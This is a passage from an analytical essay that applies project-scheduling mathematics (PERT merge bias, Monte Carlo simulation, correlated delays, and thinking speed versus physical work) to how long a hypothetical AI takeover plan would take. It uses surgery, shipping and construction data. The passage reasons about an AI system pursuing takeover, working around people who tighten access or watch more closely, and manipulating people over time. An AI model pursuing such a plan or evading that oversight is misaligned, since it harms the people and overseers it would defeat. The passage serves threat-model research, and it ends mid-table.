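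Van Slyke allowed that a large fraction of practical networks probably have one path long enough for PERT to be adequate. That is a fair defence of PERT for ordinary projects with a dominant chain of work, but a weaker one for an untried plan with several parallel branches, which is close to the conditions Klingel described.

Goman and Pecerska (2020), in *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques*, consider merge bias a decisive reason why PERT underestimates project time. They note that almost all project management courses still teach PERT and that software still includes it.

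### Why there is no general formula

The formula F(t)ⁿ works for the example plan because its branches share nothing after the research stage. Möhring's *Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2001) explains how to extend this to any network that consists only of chains and separate branches. Two independent steps in parallel combine into one step whose distribution function is the product of theirs. Two steps in sequence combine into one by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum. Repeating these two operations eventually reduces the network to a single step.

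Most networks also have cross-links. Möhring's example has seven jobs and five paths from start to end. Job 6 lies on two of the paths and job 7 on three, so a delay in job 7 lengthens three paths at once, and multiplying the paths' separate chances of finishing on time no longer gives the chance that they all do. That chance can be calculated directly by going through every combination of durations, but 30 steps with only two possible durations each have more than a billion combinations.

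Hagstrom (1988) proved in *Computational complexity of PERT problems* that calculating a project's expected duration, or its chance of finishing by a given date, is #P-complete when the steps are independent and each has just two possible durations. The calculation is therefore as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Möhring notes that the complexity of finding the expected duration is still an open question when steps can have more than two possible durations.

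The proof that the chance of an early finish is hard to calculate uses the known problem of finding the chance that an unreliable network has at least one route with no broken link. Each link becomes a step that takes a set time if the link works and no time if it fails, with the times chosen so that every route has the same total length when all its links work. The project then takes its full length exactly when some route is unbroken. A quick way to calculate the chance of an early finish would therefore also solve the network problem, which mathematicians had already shown to be #P-complete.

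Meyer, Esparza and Offtermatt (2018), in *Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic Workflow Nets*, proved that the expected time of a business process with parallel tasks is hard to compute in the worst case, even when every task takes either 0 or 1 units of time. But their algorithm solved all 642 processes in a standard collection in milliseconds each. A takeover plan with ten or twenty steps is small enough to calculate exactly, though simulation is usually easier.

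### Monte Carlo simulation

Schedule risk analysis computes the distribution of a plan's duration from the distributions of its steps' durations. This is difficult to do directly, so the usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which Van Slyke proposed for PERT networks in 1963. Each run draws a random duration for every step, finds the longest path through the network with those durations, and records the finishing date and the steps on that path.

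One run of the example plan might draw durations of 40, 95 and 130 days for the branches and finish on day 330. The average finish date across all runs estimates the mean, and the share of runs that finish by a given day estimates the chance of finishing by then. Unlike PERT's estimate, the simulated mean is not biased towards early dates.

The number of simulation runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 runs put the estimated mean within a fiftieth of a standard deviation of the true mean, with 95 per cent confidence. For the example plan, whose standard deviation is about 187 days, that is less than four days. About 18,500 runs are enough to estimate every point of the distribution to within one percentage point.

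In 1963, simulating a project with 200 activities took 20 minutes on an IBM 7090, according to Naldi and Flamini, who estimate that a good laptop in 2017 was about two million times as powerful. The 52 real projects they looked at had an average of 81 work packages, and the largest had 437, so computing time is no longer an obstacle. Trietsch and Baker say that simulation has solved the problem of merge bias, but that most managers still don't use it. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* (2005) similarly criticizes textbooks for mentioning the bias and then moving quickly on to the standard approximations.

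Hulett tells analysts to remove fixed deadlines from a schedule before simulating it, because a simulation that forces every run to meet a deadline cannot measure the risk of missing it. Limits on resources have to stay in the schedule, because branches that need the same specialist or machine can't really run in parallel, and a simulation that lets them will give a finish date that is too early. A takeover plan might have many branches on paper that all wait for the same few people, laboratories or pieces of hardware.

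Simulation does not improve the inputs. Van Slyke thought that collecting data for it was at least as hard as for PERT, because the result depends on the whole shape of each distribution and not only on its mean and variance. Nobody has data on the steps of a takeover plan, so it makes sense to run the simulation under several assumptions and see which of them change the answer. In the example plan, raising the coefficient of variation of the branch durations from 0.37 to 2 more than triples the expected duration of the three-branch stage.

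### The criticality index

Simulation also provides a measure of how critical a step is, which Kelley and Walker could not find. Van Slyke defined a step's criticality index as the probability that the step is on the longest path. If a step is on the longest path in k of n simulated runs, its estimated index is k/n.

In the example plan, the research stage has an index of 1 because every path goes through it, and each branch has an index of one third. In the example with two normally distributed branches, the one that averages 100 days has an index of 0.67, and the one that averages 80 days but has a larger spread has an index of 0.33. A manager following PERT would have watched only the longer branch.

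Shortening a step by one day shortens the plan by a day if the step is on the longest path and otherwise by nothing, so the expected saving in days is about equal to the step's index. In the example plan, cutting ten days from the research stage brings the expected end forward by ten days, while cutting ten days from a single branch brings it forward by about three. Each further day cut from that branch saves less, because the branch becomes less likely to finish last.

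Sullivan and Hayya suggest that managers give the most attention to the activities with the largest index. This helps someone looking for time to save, but the index is a poor guide to where the uncertainty comes from. The research stage has the highest possible index but contributes no uncertainty, because its duration is fixed.

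## Delays that hit several branches at once

The example plan's average of 448 days assumes that its branches are independent, which is often untrue of large projects. *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 787, which relied on about fifty main suppliers. A shortage of fasteners slowed all the assembly jobs that needed them at the same time, and problems like this eventually made the project years late.

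Delays with a common cause reduce merge bias, but they also make the length of a long plan less predictable.

### The shared delay factor

Trietsch and Baker model common delays with one extra random number. If a plan has steps 1, 2 and so on, the duration of step j is

Yⱼ = B × Xⱼ

The X's are independent, and B, the shared delay factor, is the same for every step in a given run of the plan. If B is 1.3, every step takes 30 per cent longer than it otherwise would, and if B is 0.8, every step takes 20 per cent less time. Trietsch and Baker call this "linear association". The step durations are independent in the special case where B never varies.

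The model suits lognormal durations because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of ln Y (the log-variance of Y) is the sum of the log-variances of B and X. Each branch of the example plan has a log-variance of ln 2, or 0.693. If B accounts for half of it, B and X each have a log-variance of 0.347. Each branch still has a median of 100 days and a mean of 141, but the durations of any two branches now have a correlation of 0.41.

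### Less waiting at the merge point

For two normally distributed branches with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the earlier formula needs only one change. With a correlation of ρ, the difference between the two durations has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)) instead of σ√2, so

expected finish = μ + σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, gives the same result for variables with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 20 days, the merge bias is 11.3 days for independent branches, 8.0 days at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.6 days at 0.9. The bias disappears only when the branches always take equally long. A negative correlation increases it, up to 16 days at a correlation of −1, where one branch is always as late as the other is early.

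*Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) gives a version of Clark's formula for branches with different means or spreads, in which a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂). In the earlier example with averages of 100 and 80 days, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias from 4.0 days to 1.7.

In the example plan, the shared factor B multiplies all three branches, so the expected finish time of the slowest branch is the mean of B times the expected value of the largest X. If B accounts for half the log-variance, this is 1.19 × 182, or about 216 days. The table shows the results for other shares.

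| Share of log-variance due to B | Expected finish of three branches (days) | Merge bias (days) | Chance that all finish within 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 248 | 106 | 12.5% |
| 25% | 234 | 92 | 19% |
| 50% | 216 | 75 | 25% |
| 75% | 194 | 52 | 33% |
| 90% | 174 | 33 | 39% |
| 100% | 141 | 0 | 50% |

As more of the variation comes from a common cause, the merge bias falls slowly at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of the share that is not common. If half the variation has a common cause, 70 per cent of the merge bias remains and the whole plan averages 416 days, well above PERT's 341. Correlation therefore does little to justify estimates that ignore merge points, unless the branches share nearly all their uncertainty.

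### More spread along a chain

Late and early finishes partly cancel out along a chain of independent steps, but if B is large in a particular run, all the steps are slow. For n steps of equal average length, the coefficient of variation of the total is given by

cv² = (1 + cv_B²)(1 + cv_X²/n) − 1

As n grows, the part due to X shrinks toward zero, and the total's coefficient of variation approaches that of B. The table compares the two cases using example steps that each have a coefficient of variation of 1.

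| Steps in sequence | Coefficient of variation, independent steps | Coefficient of variation, half the log-variance due to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

If step durations are assumed to be independent, dividing a plan into more steps makes its total duration seem more certain. Planners would then conclude that a project with a long chain of activities needs almost no spare time relative to its length, a consequence that Trietsch (2005) calls counterintuitive and damaging in *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers*. Someone who splits a takeover plan into fifty steps, gives each a range and simulates them independently will get a narrow range for the total, even if they know little about any of the steps.

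When the shared factor B accounts for half the log-variance, the five-step chain from earlier still averages 707 days. However, its median falls from about 640 to about 570 days, and its 90th percentile rises from about 1,100 to about 1,300 days. The chance of finishing within 250 days, the sum of the five modes, rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Most plans have both chains and merge points. The earlier plan, in which three branches have to wait for each other twice, takes 496 days on average, with a standard deviation of 264 days. If the shared factor B accounts for half the log-variance, the average falls to 433 days and the standard deviation rises to about 330.

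### Five projects from one organisation

The evidence for shared delays in real projects includes a small data set that Lilit Gevorgyan collected for a master's thesis. It covers five projects that one organisation ran under the same manager. For each project, Trietsch and Baker added up all the activity durations, as if the activities had run one after another. They then used the estimates to calculate how likely a total no larger than the actual one would be if the durations were independent.

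If independence held and the estimates were unbiased, the five probabilities should be scattered evenly between 0 and 1. They were 0.0009, 0.0071, 0.3883, 0.8320 and 0.9968. Three of the five outcomes fell below the 1st or above the 99th percentile, which would happen by chance about once in 13,000 such sets. Optimistic estimates can't be the main explanation, because two of the extreme projects took far less time than predicted and only one took far more. The calculation must have made the spread too small. (In a second family of nine projects, biased estimates were the main problem.)

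Trietsch and Baker then simulated each project with a shared factor, using the other four as its history, and the results were statistically plausible. This is a weak test because five data points can rarely rule out a model with a wide spread. The data were also crude. *Research Notes for Appendix A* reports that the estimates were in whole months, which the researchers counted as four weeks each, while nearly all the actual durations were in weeks. It recommends further validation, preferably by other people. The test also adds up the activities, so it checks only the spread of a chain's total duration, not the wait at merge points.

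Colin and Vanhoucke used the larger collection of 51 projects to calibrate the distribution of single steps. They left out linear association because it matters only when simulating a whole project, so their work did not settle the question. There is reasonable evidence that delays within a project are correlated, but no good general figure for how much of the variation is shared, so the 50 per cent used here is an assumption.

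### When nobody knows the correlation

Planners usually have to guess correlations, and Trietsch and Baker say there is no established method for doing so. Trietsch and Baker would estimate B from an organisation's past projects, but there are no past takeovers to use. An alternative is to calculate the worst effect that any pattern of dependence could have.

*Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find the highest possible chance of missing a deadline when the planner knows only the distribution of each step's duration. For branches that meet at a single merge point, this reduces to Boole's union bound, under which the chance that at least one branch is late is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each of the three example branches has a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 291 days. The chance that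 at least one does is therefore between 10 per cent, if they are always late together, and 30 per cent, if no two are ever late together. If the branches are independent, it is 27 per cent.

The average has a similar limit. The paper uses a 1979 formula by Meilijson and Nádas for the largest possible expected duration, which gives 278 days for the three branches of the example plan. This worst case occurs when exactly one branch in every run draws a duration from the longest third of its range. If the distribution of each branch is right, the whole plan therefore averages between 341 and 478 days, however the branches depend on each other. The average for independent branches, 448 days, is in the upper part of that range.

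Knowing some of the correlations can narrow the range. In *Exploiting Partial Correlations in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Padmanabhan, Natarajan and Murthy (2018) calculate the largest possible expected duration from each step's mean and the correlations within separate groups of steps, assuming nothing about correlations between groups.

Wu and colleagues use ranges of delay instead of probabilities. They group the steps that depend on the same supplier, team or service, set a range for the delays in each group, and look for the combination of a few disrupted groups that makes the project longest. Checking each group separately can miss delays that appear only when several groups are disrupted together. Suppose a branch has ten days of float, and a supplier problem and a power problem would each delay it by ten days. Either one alone leaves the end date unchanged, but both together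 delay the project by ten days.

Assuming independence can make the worst-case completion time far too short. This is consistent with the finding that shared delays reduce merge bias, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. The table of merge bias keeps the distribution of each branch the same and changes only how the branches vary together, so the common delays are already in the estimates. If the estimator left them out, B comes on top of the original estimates and everything takes longer. With B as variable as before, the three branches then take an average of 1.19 × 248, or about 295 days, instead of 216. Anyone arguing that correlation shortens a takeover first needs to check whether the branch estimates included the common causes.

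### What the branches of a takeover plan would have in common

No data exist on delays in takeover attempts, so the following is reasoning from the model. Three causes seem likely to delay several branches at once.

The first is a mistaken model of the world. In Trietsch's 2005 model, the dependence between activities comes from bias in the estimates, and one AI system that plans every branch would be a single source of bias. If it expects outside organisations to respond in a day and they take a week, every branch that involves them runs late. Giving each branch to a separate copy of the system would not help much, since the copies would start with the same beliefs. Similarly, a human writing a takeover scenario who overestimates how quickly AI systems can get things done in the physical world will probably make that mistake in every step. The error can also go the other way and make the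 whole plan faster than expected.

Shared inputs are another likely cause. Branches that seem unrelated may all need computing hardware, electricity or parts from the same few suppliers. But a shared resource does not always make branches late together. Wu and colleagues distinguish a service such as compressed air or a common IT platform, whose loss slows every job that uses it, from a unique expert or machine whose absence delays one job at a time. Giving that expert or machine to one branch takes it away from another, which can make the branches' durations negatively correlated and so increase merge bias. Losing a shared input can also stop a backup along with the branch it was meant to replace.

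Finally, people who notice one branch may tighten access or watch more closely, and so slow down the others. A single multiplier describes this badly, because B is supposed to be independent of the X's, while a reaction becomes more likely the longer the work takes. A reaction also affects only the work that remains. Suppose the branches would take 70, 110 and 190 days, as in the earlier run, and on day 120 a reaction doubles the time needed for all unfinished work. The first two branches have finished, but the third still has 70 days of work left, which now takes 140. It ends on day 260, and the plan takes 460 days instead of 390. A reaction early in the plan would slow all the branches and act much like B, but a late one delays the slowest branch most and lengthens the wait at the merge point.

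## What faster planning shortens and what variation it leaves

The example plan opens with research that would take human researchers 200 days. An AI system might think ten or a hundred times faster than that, and many takeover stories have short timelines because they assume this. But some of the work in a plan doesn't speed up when the planner thinks faster. Ships still take weeks to cross an ocean, concrete has to cure, cell cultures have to grow, machines break down, and an official may still take three weeks to answer a letter.

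### Thinking time and outside time

Call the part of a step that consists of research, design and decisions by the planner its thinking time, C, measured at human speed. Everything else is outside time, W: transport, construction, curing, growth, repairs and the decisions of other people. If the AI system thinks s times as fast as people do, and W does not depend on C, then

duration = C/s + W

variance of the duration = Var(C)/s² + Var(W)

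The If Anyone Builds It web page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, uses a shopping trip to show that speeding up one part of a task doesn't shorten the rest. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the riding to 12 minutes, but picking out items still takes an hour, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even a car a thousand times as fast as the horse could not make the trip more than three times as fast.

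The second formula sets a similar limit on how predictable a step can become. Suppose thinking takes 80 days on average with a standard deviation of 80, and outside work takes 60 days with a standard deviation of 60. At human speed, the step averages 140 days with a standard deviation of 100. A tenfold speed-up in thinking cuts these to 68 and 60.5 days. A further tenfold speed-up takes seven more days off the average and half a day off the standard deviation. The standard deviation can never fall below 60, because faster thinking leaves Var(W) unchanged. Even a modest speed-up gets close to that limit, because the formula divides the thinking variance by the square of s.

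The step's duration also becomes more variable relative to its average. Its coefficient of variation rises from 0.71 at human speed to 0.99 at a hundredfold speed-up, because the speed-up reduces the average by a larger proportion than it reduces the standard deviation.

If C and W are correlated, the variance gains a third term, 2Cov(C, W)/s. That term also shrinks as s grows, so the variance still approaches Var(W). Yudkowsky and Soares dispute a more serious assumption, that extra thinking leaves W unchanged.

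### The example plan at three speeds

In the example plan, the research stage is all thinking time and the three branches are all outside time. The next table gives the plan's duration at three thinking speeds, with a 90 per cent range that runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Speed-up | Research stage (days) | Point estimate from medians | Expected total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
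| 1 | 200 | 300 | 448 | 276–785 |
| 10 | 20 | 120 | 268 | 96–605 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 250 | 78–587 |

The first tenfold speed-up saves 180 days and the second saves 18. No speed-up can bring the expected total below 248 days, the average for the three branches alone, so even instant thinking makes this plan only 1.8 times as fast. The 90 per cent range is 509 days wide in every row.

The point estimate gets worse as the AI system gets faster. At human speed, the true average is one and a half times the sum of the medians. At a hundredfold speed-up, it is almost two and a half times the sum, because the fixed research stage, the only part the point estimate got right, now takes almost no time. Shortening a takeover estimate by assuming that the AI system thinks faster therefore makes it depend more on the figures for physical work, so those figures need more care.

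Uncertainty about how hard the research is adds a lot to the variation in the plan's length when humans do the research, but almost nothing when a very fast thinker does. If the research stage had a random duration, averaging 200 days at human speed with a standard deviation of 200, the whole plan would have a standard deviation of about 274 days at human speed, 188 at a tenfold speed-up and 187 at a hundredfold one.

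### The critical path moves to the physical branches

A speed-up can also change which work sets the finishing date. Suppose a thinking task that takes exactly 1,000 days at human speed replaces the research stage, and runs alongside the three branches instead of before them. The plan ends when the task and all three branches have finished.

| Speed-up | Thinking task (days) | Chance that a branch finishes last | Expected finish (days) | Gain over human speed |
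|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 1,003 | – |
| 2 | 500 | 8% | 517 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 49% | 283 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 88% | 251 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | almost 100% | 248 | 4.0 |

At human speed the thinking task is the critical path in more than 99 runs out of 100, and merge bias adds three days to a plan of nearly three years, so a planner could ignore the branches. At a fivefold speed-up, the thinking and a branch are about equally likely to finish last. Beyond a tenfold speed-up, the branches set the finish nearly every time, and even faster thinking shortens the plan by almost nothing.

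At a hundredfold speed-up, the average gain is fourfold, much less than estimates based on a single duration for each branch would suggest. Using the median of 100 days would give a tenfold gain, from 1,000 days to 100. The mode of 50 days would give a twentyfold gain, and PERT's mean of 141 days a gain of about sevenfold. A tenfold gain requires all three branches to finish within 100 days, which happens in one run out of eight, and a twentyfold gain occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred.

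The same spread in branch durations therefore goes from adding three days to determining the whole schedule. Planners would not have learned this from human projects of this shape, because the branches would hardly ever have caused a delay.

### How much physical work varies

The floor matters only if W varies a lot. Hospitals record a great deal of physical work by skilled people who know beforehand exactly what they are going to do. Such work is better evidence on whether W varies than work that beginners do badly, because a superhuman planner might not make beginners' mistakes.

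Strum, May and Vargas (2000), in *Modeling the uncertainty of surgical procedure times*, studied 40,076 operations at a large teaching hospital. They grouped the operations into 1,580 combinations of procedure and type of anaesthesia and tested whether the times in each group fitted a normal or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal fitted better across a large and varied set of operations, so operating times have a long right tail, as the example branches do. The test sometimes wrongly rejected the lognormal, for instance when staff had rounded the times or a group mixed different sorts of case.

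*Preventing Prolonged Times to Awakening While Mitigating the Risk of Patient Awareness*, a study of when to turn off anaesthetic gas, reports the time from when the surgeon starts closing the wound to the end of surgery. Across 29,626 cases of 244 procedures, this stretch lasts about 22 minutes on average, and its coefficient of variation for a given procedure averages 0.70. That is close to the median in Colin and Vanhoucke's project data, even though the surgeon has done the procedure before and the patient is already on the table. A whole operation should vary less relative to its length, since delays in different parts partly cancel.

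The spread across all operations is wider. Kabata, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration*, analysed 63,206 planned operations at two Japanese hospitals between 2021 and 2024. The median operation took 127 minutes, and the middle half took between 68 and 234. The upper quartile is 1.84 times the median, and the median is 1.87 times the lower quartile. These ratios would be equal in a lognormal distribution, and a lognormal with these quartiles has a coefficient of variation of about 1.15. Much of that spread comes from differences between small and large operations, which a planner knows about in advance.

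Sea freight passes through many hands and often runs late. Sea-Intelligence, which tracks more than 60 container lines on 34 routes, found that 61.4 per cent of ships arrived on time in October 2025 and that late ships were 4.98 days behind schedule on average (*Global schedule reliability drops to 61.4% in October 2025*, 2025). A year later only 46.6 per cent arrived on time and late ships were 6.34 days behind, according to MundoMaritimo's *Maersk lidera la confiabilidad de itinerarios entre las principales líneas navieras* (2026). Estimates vary by firm. For September 2026 Sea-Intelligence reported 50.6 per cent on time, while Xeneta reported 27 per cent in PortNews' *Global container schedule reliability falls to 27%, lowest since February* (2026). Xeneta also reported that only 4 per cent of ships from the Far East to Europe arrived on time, with an average delay of 9.9 days.

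A delay of six or ten days is short compared with a voyage of a month or more, so ordinary shipping delays are proportionally smaller than delays in surgery. Freight also has rare stoppages, which average delays describe badly. PortNews' *Global seaborne trade growth to grind to a halt in 2026* (2026), citing a United Nations review, reports that shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by about 95 per cent within days of war breaking out in the Middle East in late February 2026. A plan with cargo in the Persian Gulf that week had a branch of unknown length.

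The best-measured construction case is a house-building project, which had the smallest spread in Trietsch and Baker's data, a coefficient of variation of 0.37. The line they fitted to its records implies that a typical step took about 24 per cent less time than estimated. Shortening every estimate by the same factor would correct for this but leave the spread unchanged.

These figures suggest that 1 is on the high side for the branches if the work is familiar. At 0.7, the three branches would take 192 days on average instead of 248, with a 90 per cent range 301 days wide. At 0.37, they would take 140 days, with a range 125 days wide. But people in operating theatres and on building sites repeat the same kinds of work, and a takeover plan would include physical work that nobody has done.

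### What better information removes

Some of the variation in W is only ignorance. A surgeon who has not seen the scans can't tell a short operation from a long one, and the scans settle part of the question. The variance of a duration splits exactly into the part that some piece of information explains and the part it leaves:

Var(W) = Var(E[W | information]) + E[Var(W | information)]

The first term is how much the forecast moves when the planner learns the information. The second is the average variance that remains afterwards.

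Hospitals have started to forecast operating times with machine learning, which gives good measurements of how much variation better information removes and how much remains. *Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model* compares the forecast built into a hospital's electronic records with a model that uses much more of what staff know before the operation. The built-in forecast explained 50 per cent of the variance and the new model 78 per cent, so better information removed more than half of the unexplained variance. The typical error (the root mean squared error) fell from 91 minutes to 61.

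The hospital had no average time from earlier operations for about 22 per cent of the cases. The new model's forecast was within half an hour of the true time for 35 per cent of these cases, against 29 per cent for the old forecast. An untried step in a takeover plan is more like these cases than like a routine operation.

Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, separated bias from spread in duration estimates, using data from 17,246 operations at three hospitals. The surgeons' estimates were more than 18 minutes too short on average. A neural network brought the average error to about zero, but its forecasts were still off by an average of 31.8 minutes in either direction. A planner without self-deception would avoid the consistent underestimate but still face this variation.

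Results like these may overstate the models' accuracy. Kabata and colleagues cite a review of 103 machine learning studies on care around operations, of which only 13 per cent had tested their model on outside data. But today's models work from a few dozen facts in a patient's file. A superhuman planner could measure more and reason better about what it measured, so the 61 minutes left over are a limit of current forecasting, not a fixed minimum.

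Forecasting how long an operation will take doesn't shorten it. Suppose the AI system knew the exact duration of all three example branches on the first day. In the run where they take 70, 110 and 190 days, the stage would still end on day 190. Averaged over all runs, the plan at a hundredfold speed-up would still take 250 days, because merge bias remains even when the planner has no uncertainty. Perfect foresight shortens the plan only if the planner can act on it, for instance by choosing a different step or starting the slow branch earlier.

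Even if an AI system could forecast its own finishing date to the day, a human writing about it beforehand would not have the system's information and would still face the 509-day range.

### The case that a better planner would cut the variance too

The best argument against treating Var(W) as a floor is that the planner chooses which outside work to do. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that very fast thinkers would end up waiting for results, but describes ways they could reduce the waiting. They could think until they see that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many quick and unreliable tests side by side, combine several experiments into one, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. They could also skip a test by designing something that works whichever way the open question turns out.

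People already plan more when real-world trials take a long time. Software engineers try things and fix what breaks, because each trial takes little time or effort. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they spend years getting the design right and include general instruments that can run experiments thought up after launch. The Human Genome Project finished two years before its fifteen-year deadline, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to researchers repeatedly finding the bottleneck and working on it.

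According to this argument, W in the formula depends on thinking. A thinker a thousand times as fast as people could spend the equivalent of ten years working out how to save one week of laboratory time and still save time overall, because the thinking would take less than four days. It can also think while it waits, which adds no delay. At a hundredfold speed-up, a branch of 100 days gives the planner the equivalent of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to look for problems.

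The argument works well for experiments. A test that the planner no longer needs has no variance, and removing a branch from a merge point shortens the wait. It works less well for steps whose product is a physical thing. Thinking can't replace a building or a delivery in the way that it can replace a test. (A system with its own robots could take over some of that work, which is one of the main disputes about published timelines.)

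Parallel tests also bring back merge bias. Suppose ten tests with a median of 20 days each replace one test with a median of 100 days, and all have a coefficient of variation of 1. If the planner has to wait for all ten, they take 82 days on average, against 141 for the single test, so tests that are five times as fast cut the average wait by only about 40 per cent. If any seven results are enough, the average wait is about 29 days. A good planner would design the experiment so that it can finish without the slowest tests, which saves time without better forecasting.

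### Forecasting limits

Forecasting runs into chaos, which in physics means that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits any planner, however intelligent. If an initial error δ grows at a rate λ and a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. Heninger (2023) calculates this for pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces, and measuring ten times more precisely would add between one and two bounces.

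Weather also limits how far ahead a planner can predict. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from past climate records. Xeneta blamed the shipping delays of 2026 partly on typhoons that hit Asia from July to early September. A planner who books cargo in May can't know about a particular typhoon in August, but it can know that August is typhoon season, because the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its course is not. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably.

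Knowing the statistics helps a lot. A planner that has them would not mistake the most likely duration for the mean. It could also avoid the season that causes delays, but only by waiting until it is over, which replaces an uncertain delay with a certain one. This reduces the variance but may not shorten the expected duration.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people could not plan either, and they do. A planner can avoid a chaotic system or control it, as engineers do when they hold a double pendulum upright by vibrating it quickly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader similarly wrote that a good adviser would propose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another noted that steering a chaotic system takes constant intervention, because the system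 drifts off again once the intervention stops.

These points fairly answer the claim that chaos would stop a takeover, which is what most of the argument is about. They are less useful for estimating how long a takeover would take. Going around the weather requires a detour, and controlling a process requires putting sensors and machinery in place, which is more outside work that takes time.

### Monitoring, reliable suppliers and other people

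When a machine fails, the lost days include the time people take to notice the failure, find the cause and decide what to do. A system that watches every sensor and thinks quickly could cut all of that to minutes, but it would still have to wait for a spare part to arrive. Some of the variation that project records show as outside time is therefore due to slow human attention, so the measured spreads overstate W's variance for such a system. The surgery, shipping and construction data don't show how much of the variation comes from this.

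The shipping data give a rough test of how much choosing reliable steps helps. In September 2026 the average line was on time for 50.6 per cent of arrivals, according to PortNews' *Global liner schedule reliability rises to 50.6% after three monthly falls* (2026). Among the 13 largest lines, the best (Maersk) was on time for 64.8 per cent and the worst (Wan Hai) for 26.7 per cent. Choosing Maersk over Wan Hai would therefore more than double the rate of on-time arrivals, but Maersk's ships still arrived late more than a third of the time. If each of the three branches depended on one Maersk arrival, and these were independent, all three would be on time in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the average line.

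The best choice in spring may also not be the best by autumn. Xeneta's on-time figure for the Gemini Cooperation, the alliance between Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, fell from 70 per cent in June to 40 per cent in September, when every line Xeneta monitors had its longest average delay in a year. Picking a reliable supplier reduces delays specific to one supplier but does little about causes that affect all suppliers.

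Other people's decisions are the hardest part to judge. In September 2026, Knowler reported in *Port strikes hit Europe as schedule reliability drops to single digits* that dockworkers in Germany had walked out and Dutch unions were about to strike. Some shipping lines changed their routes without notice while the ships were at sea, according to a report by the freight company DHL, summarised in MundoMaritimo's *Retorno al Canal de Suez no garantiza una reducción de las tarifas* (2026). A planner could have guessed that strikes were likely, but to predict the day it would have needed to know what the union members would decide, possibly before they knew themselves.

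*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the gap between fast technology and slow people "asymmetric acceleration". Human brains and social interactions are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. These two causes of delay affect the variance differently. A committee that meets every three months adds a long wait but little variance, because the planner can check its calendar and time the request. How the committee votes, or whether it postpones the question, stays uncertain until it happens.

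Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would also make people harder to manipulate over long periods. A LessWrong reader replied that people are easy to manipulate and that others of ordinary intelligence do it all the time. Both could be right, because a planner may be able to get most people to agree to most things eventually without knowing whether a particular person will take two days or twenty.

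### How much the answer depends on this

The size of the effect is easier to settle than the dispute. The next table shows the example plan at a hundredfold speed-up, assuming the planner removes a given share of each branch's variation, measured as log-variance. This means making the branches less variable, because forecasting alone would not change the average. The median of each branch stays at 100 days.

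| Share of variation removed | Expected total (days) | Width of the 90% range (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 509 |
| 50% | 184 | 267 |
| 75% | 151 | 155 |
| 100% | 102 | 0 |

Removing half of the variation saves 66 days, more than three times the saving from raising the speed-up from ten to a hundred. Once an AI system thinks ten times as fast as people, the length of this plan depends much more on how much the system can reduce variation in the physical work than on how much faster it can think. Most of the argument over fast takeovers has been about thinking speed. The medians give an estimate of about 100 days, which is right only in the last row, where every branch takes exactly its median time.

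## What a planner can do about uncertain steps: alternatives, backups and replanning

A plan that needs all three of its branches has to wait for the slowest, but if any one of them would do, it waits only for the fastest, and variation in their durations then shortens the plan on average. This is the main way to counter merge bias. A capable planner would look for several ways of doing each step, start them all and use whichever finished first.

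### Any, some or all

If F(t) is the chance that one branch finishes within t days, the chance that at least one of n independent branches does is

1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ

In the example plan, the chance that at least one of the three branches has finished reaches one half on day 51, when each branch alone has a 21 per cent chance of having finished. A plan may instead need more than one branch but not all of them, such as two out of three. The chance that at least two finish within t days is 3F(t)² − 2F(t)³. This is one half when F(t) is one half, so the median is 100 days, the same as for a single branch.

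| What must finish | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Chance of finishing within 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 51 | 60 | 87.5% |
| Any two of three | 100 | 117 | 50% |
| All three | 198 | 248 | 12.5% |

Including the 200 days of research, the whole plan averages about 260, 317 or 448 days. The 300-day point estimate is much too short for the plan as drawn, but too long if one branch is enough.

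The next table varies the spread and keeps each branch's median at 100 days.

| Coefficient of variation | Mean, any one of three (days) | Mean, all three (days) |
|---|---|---|
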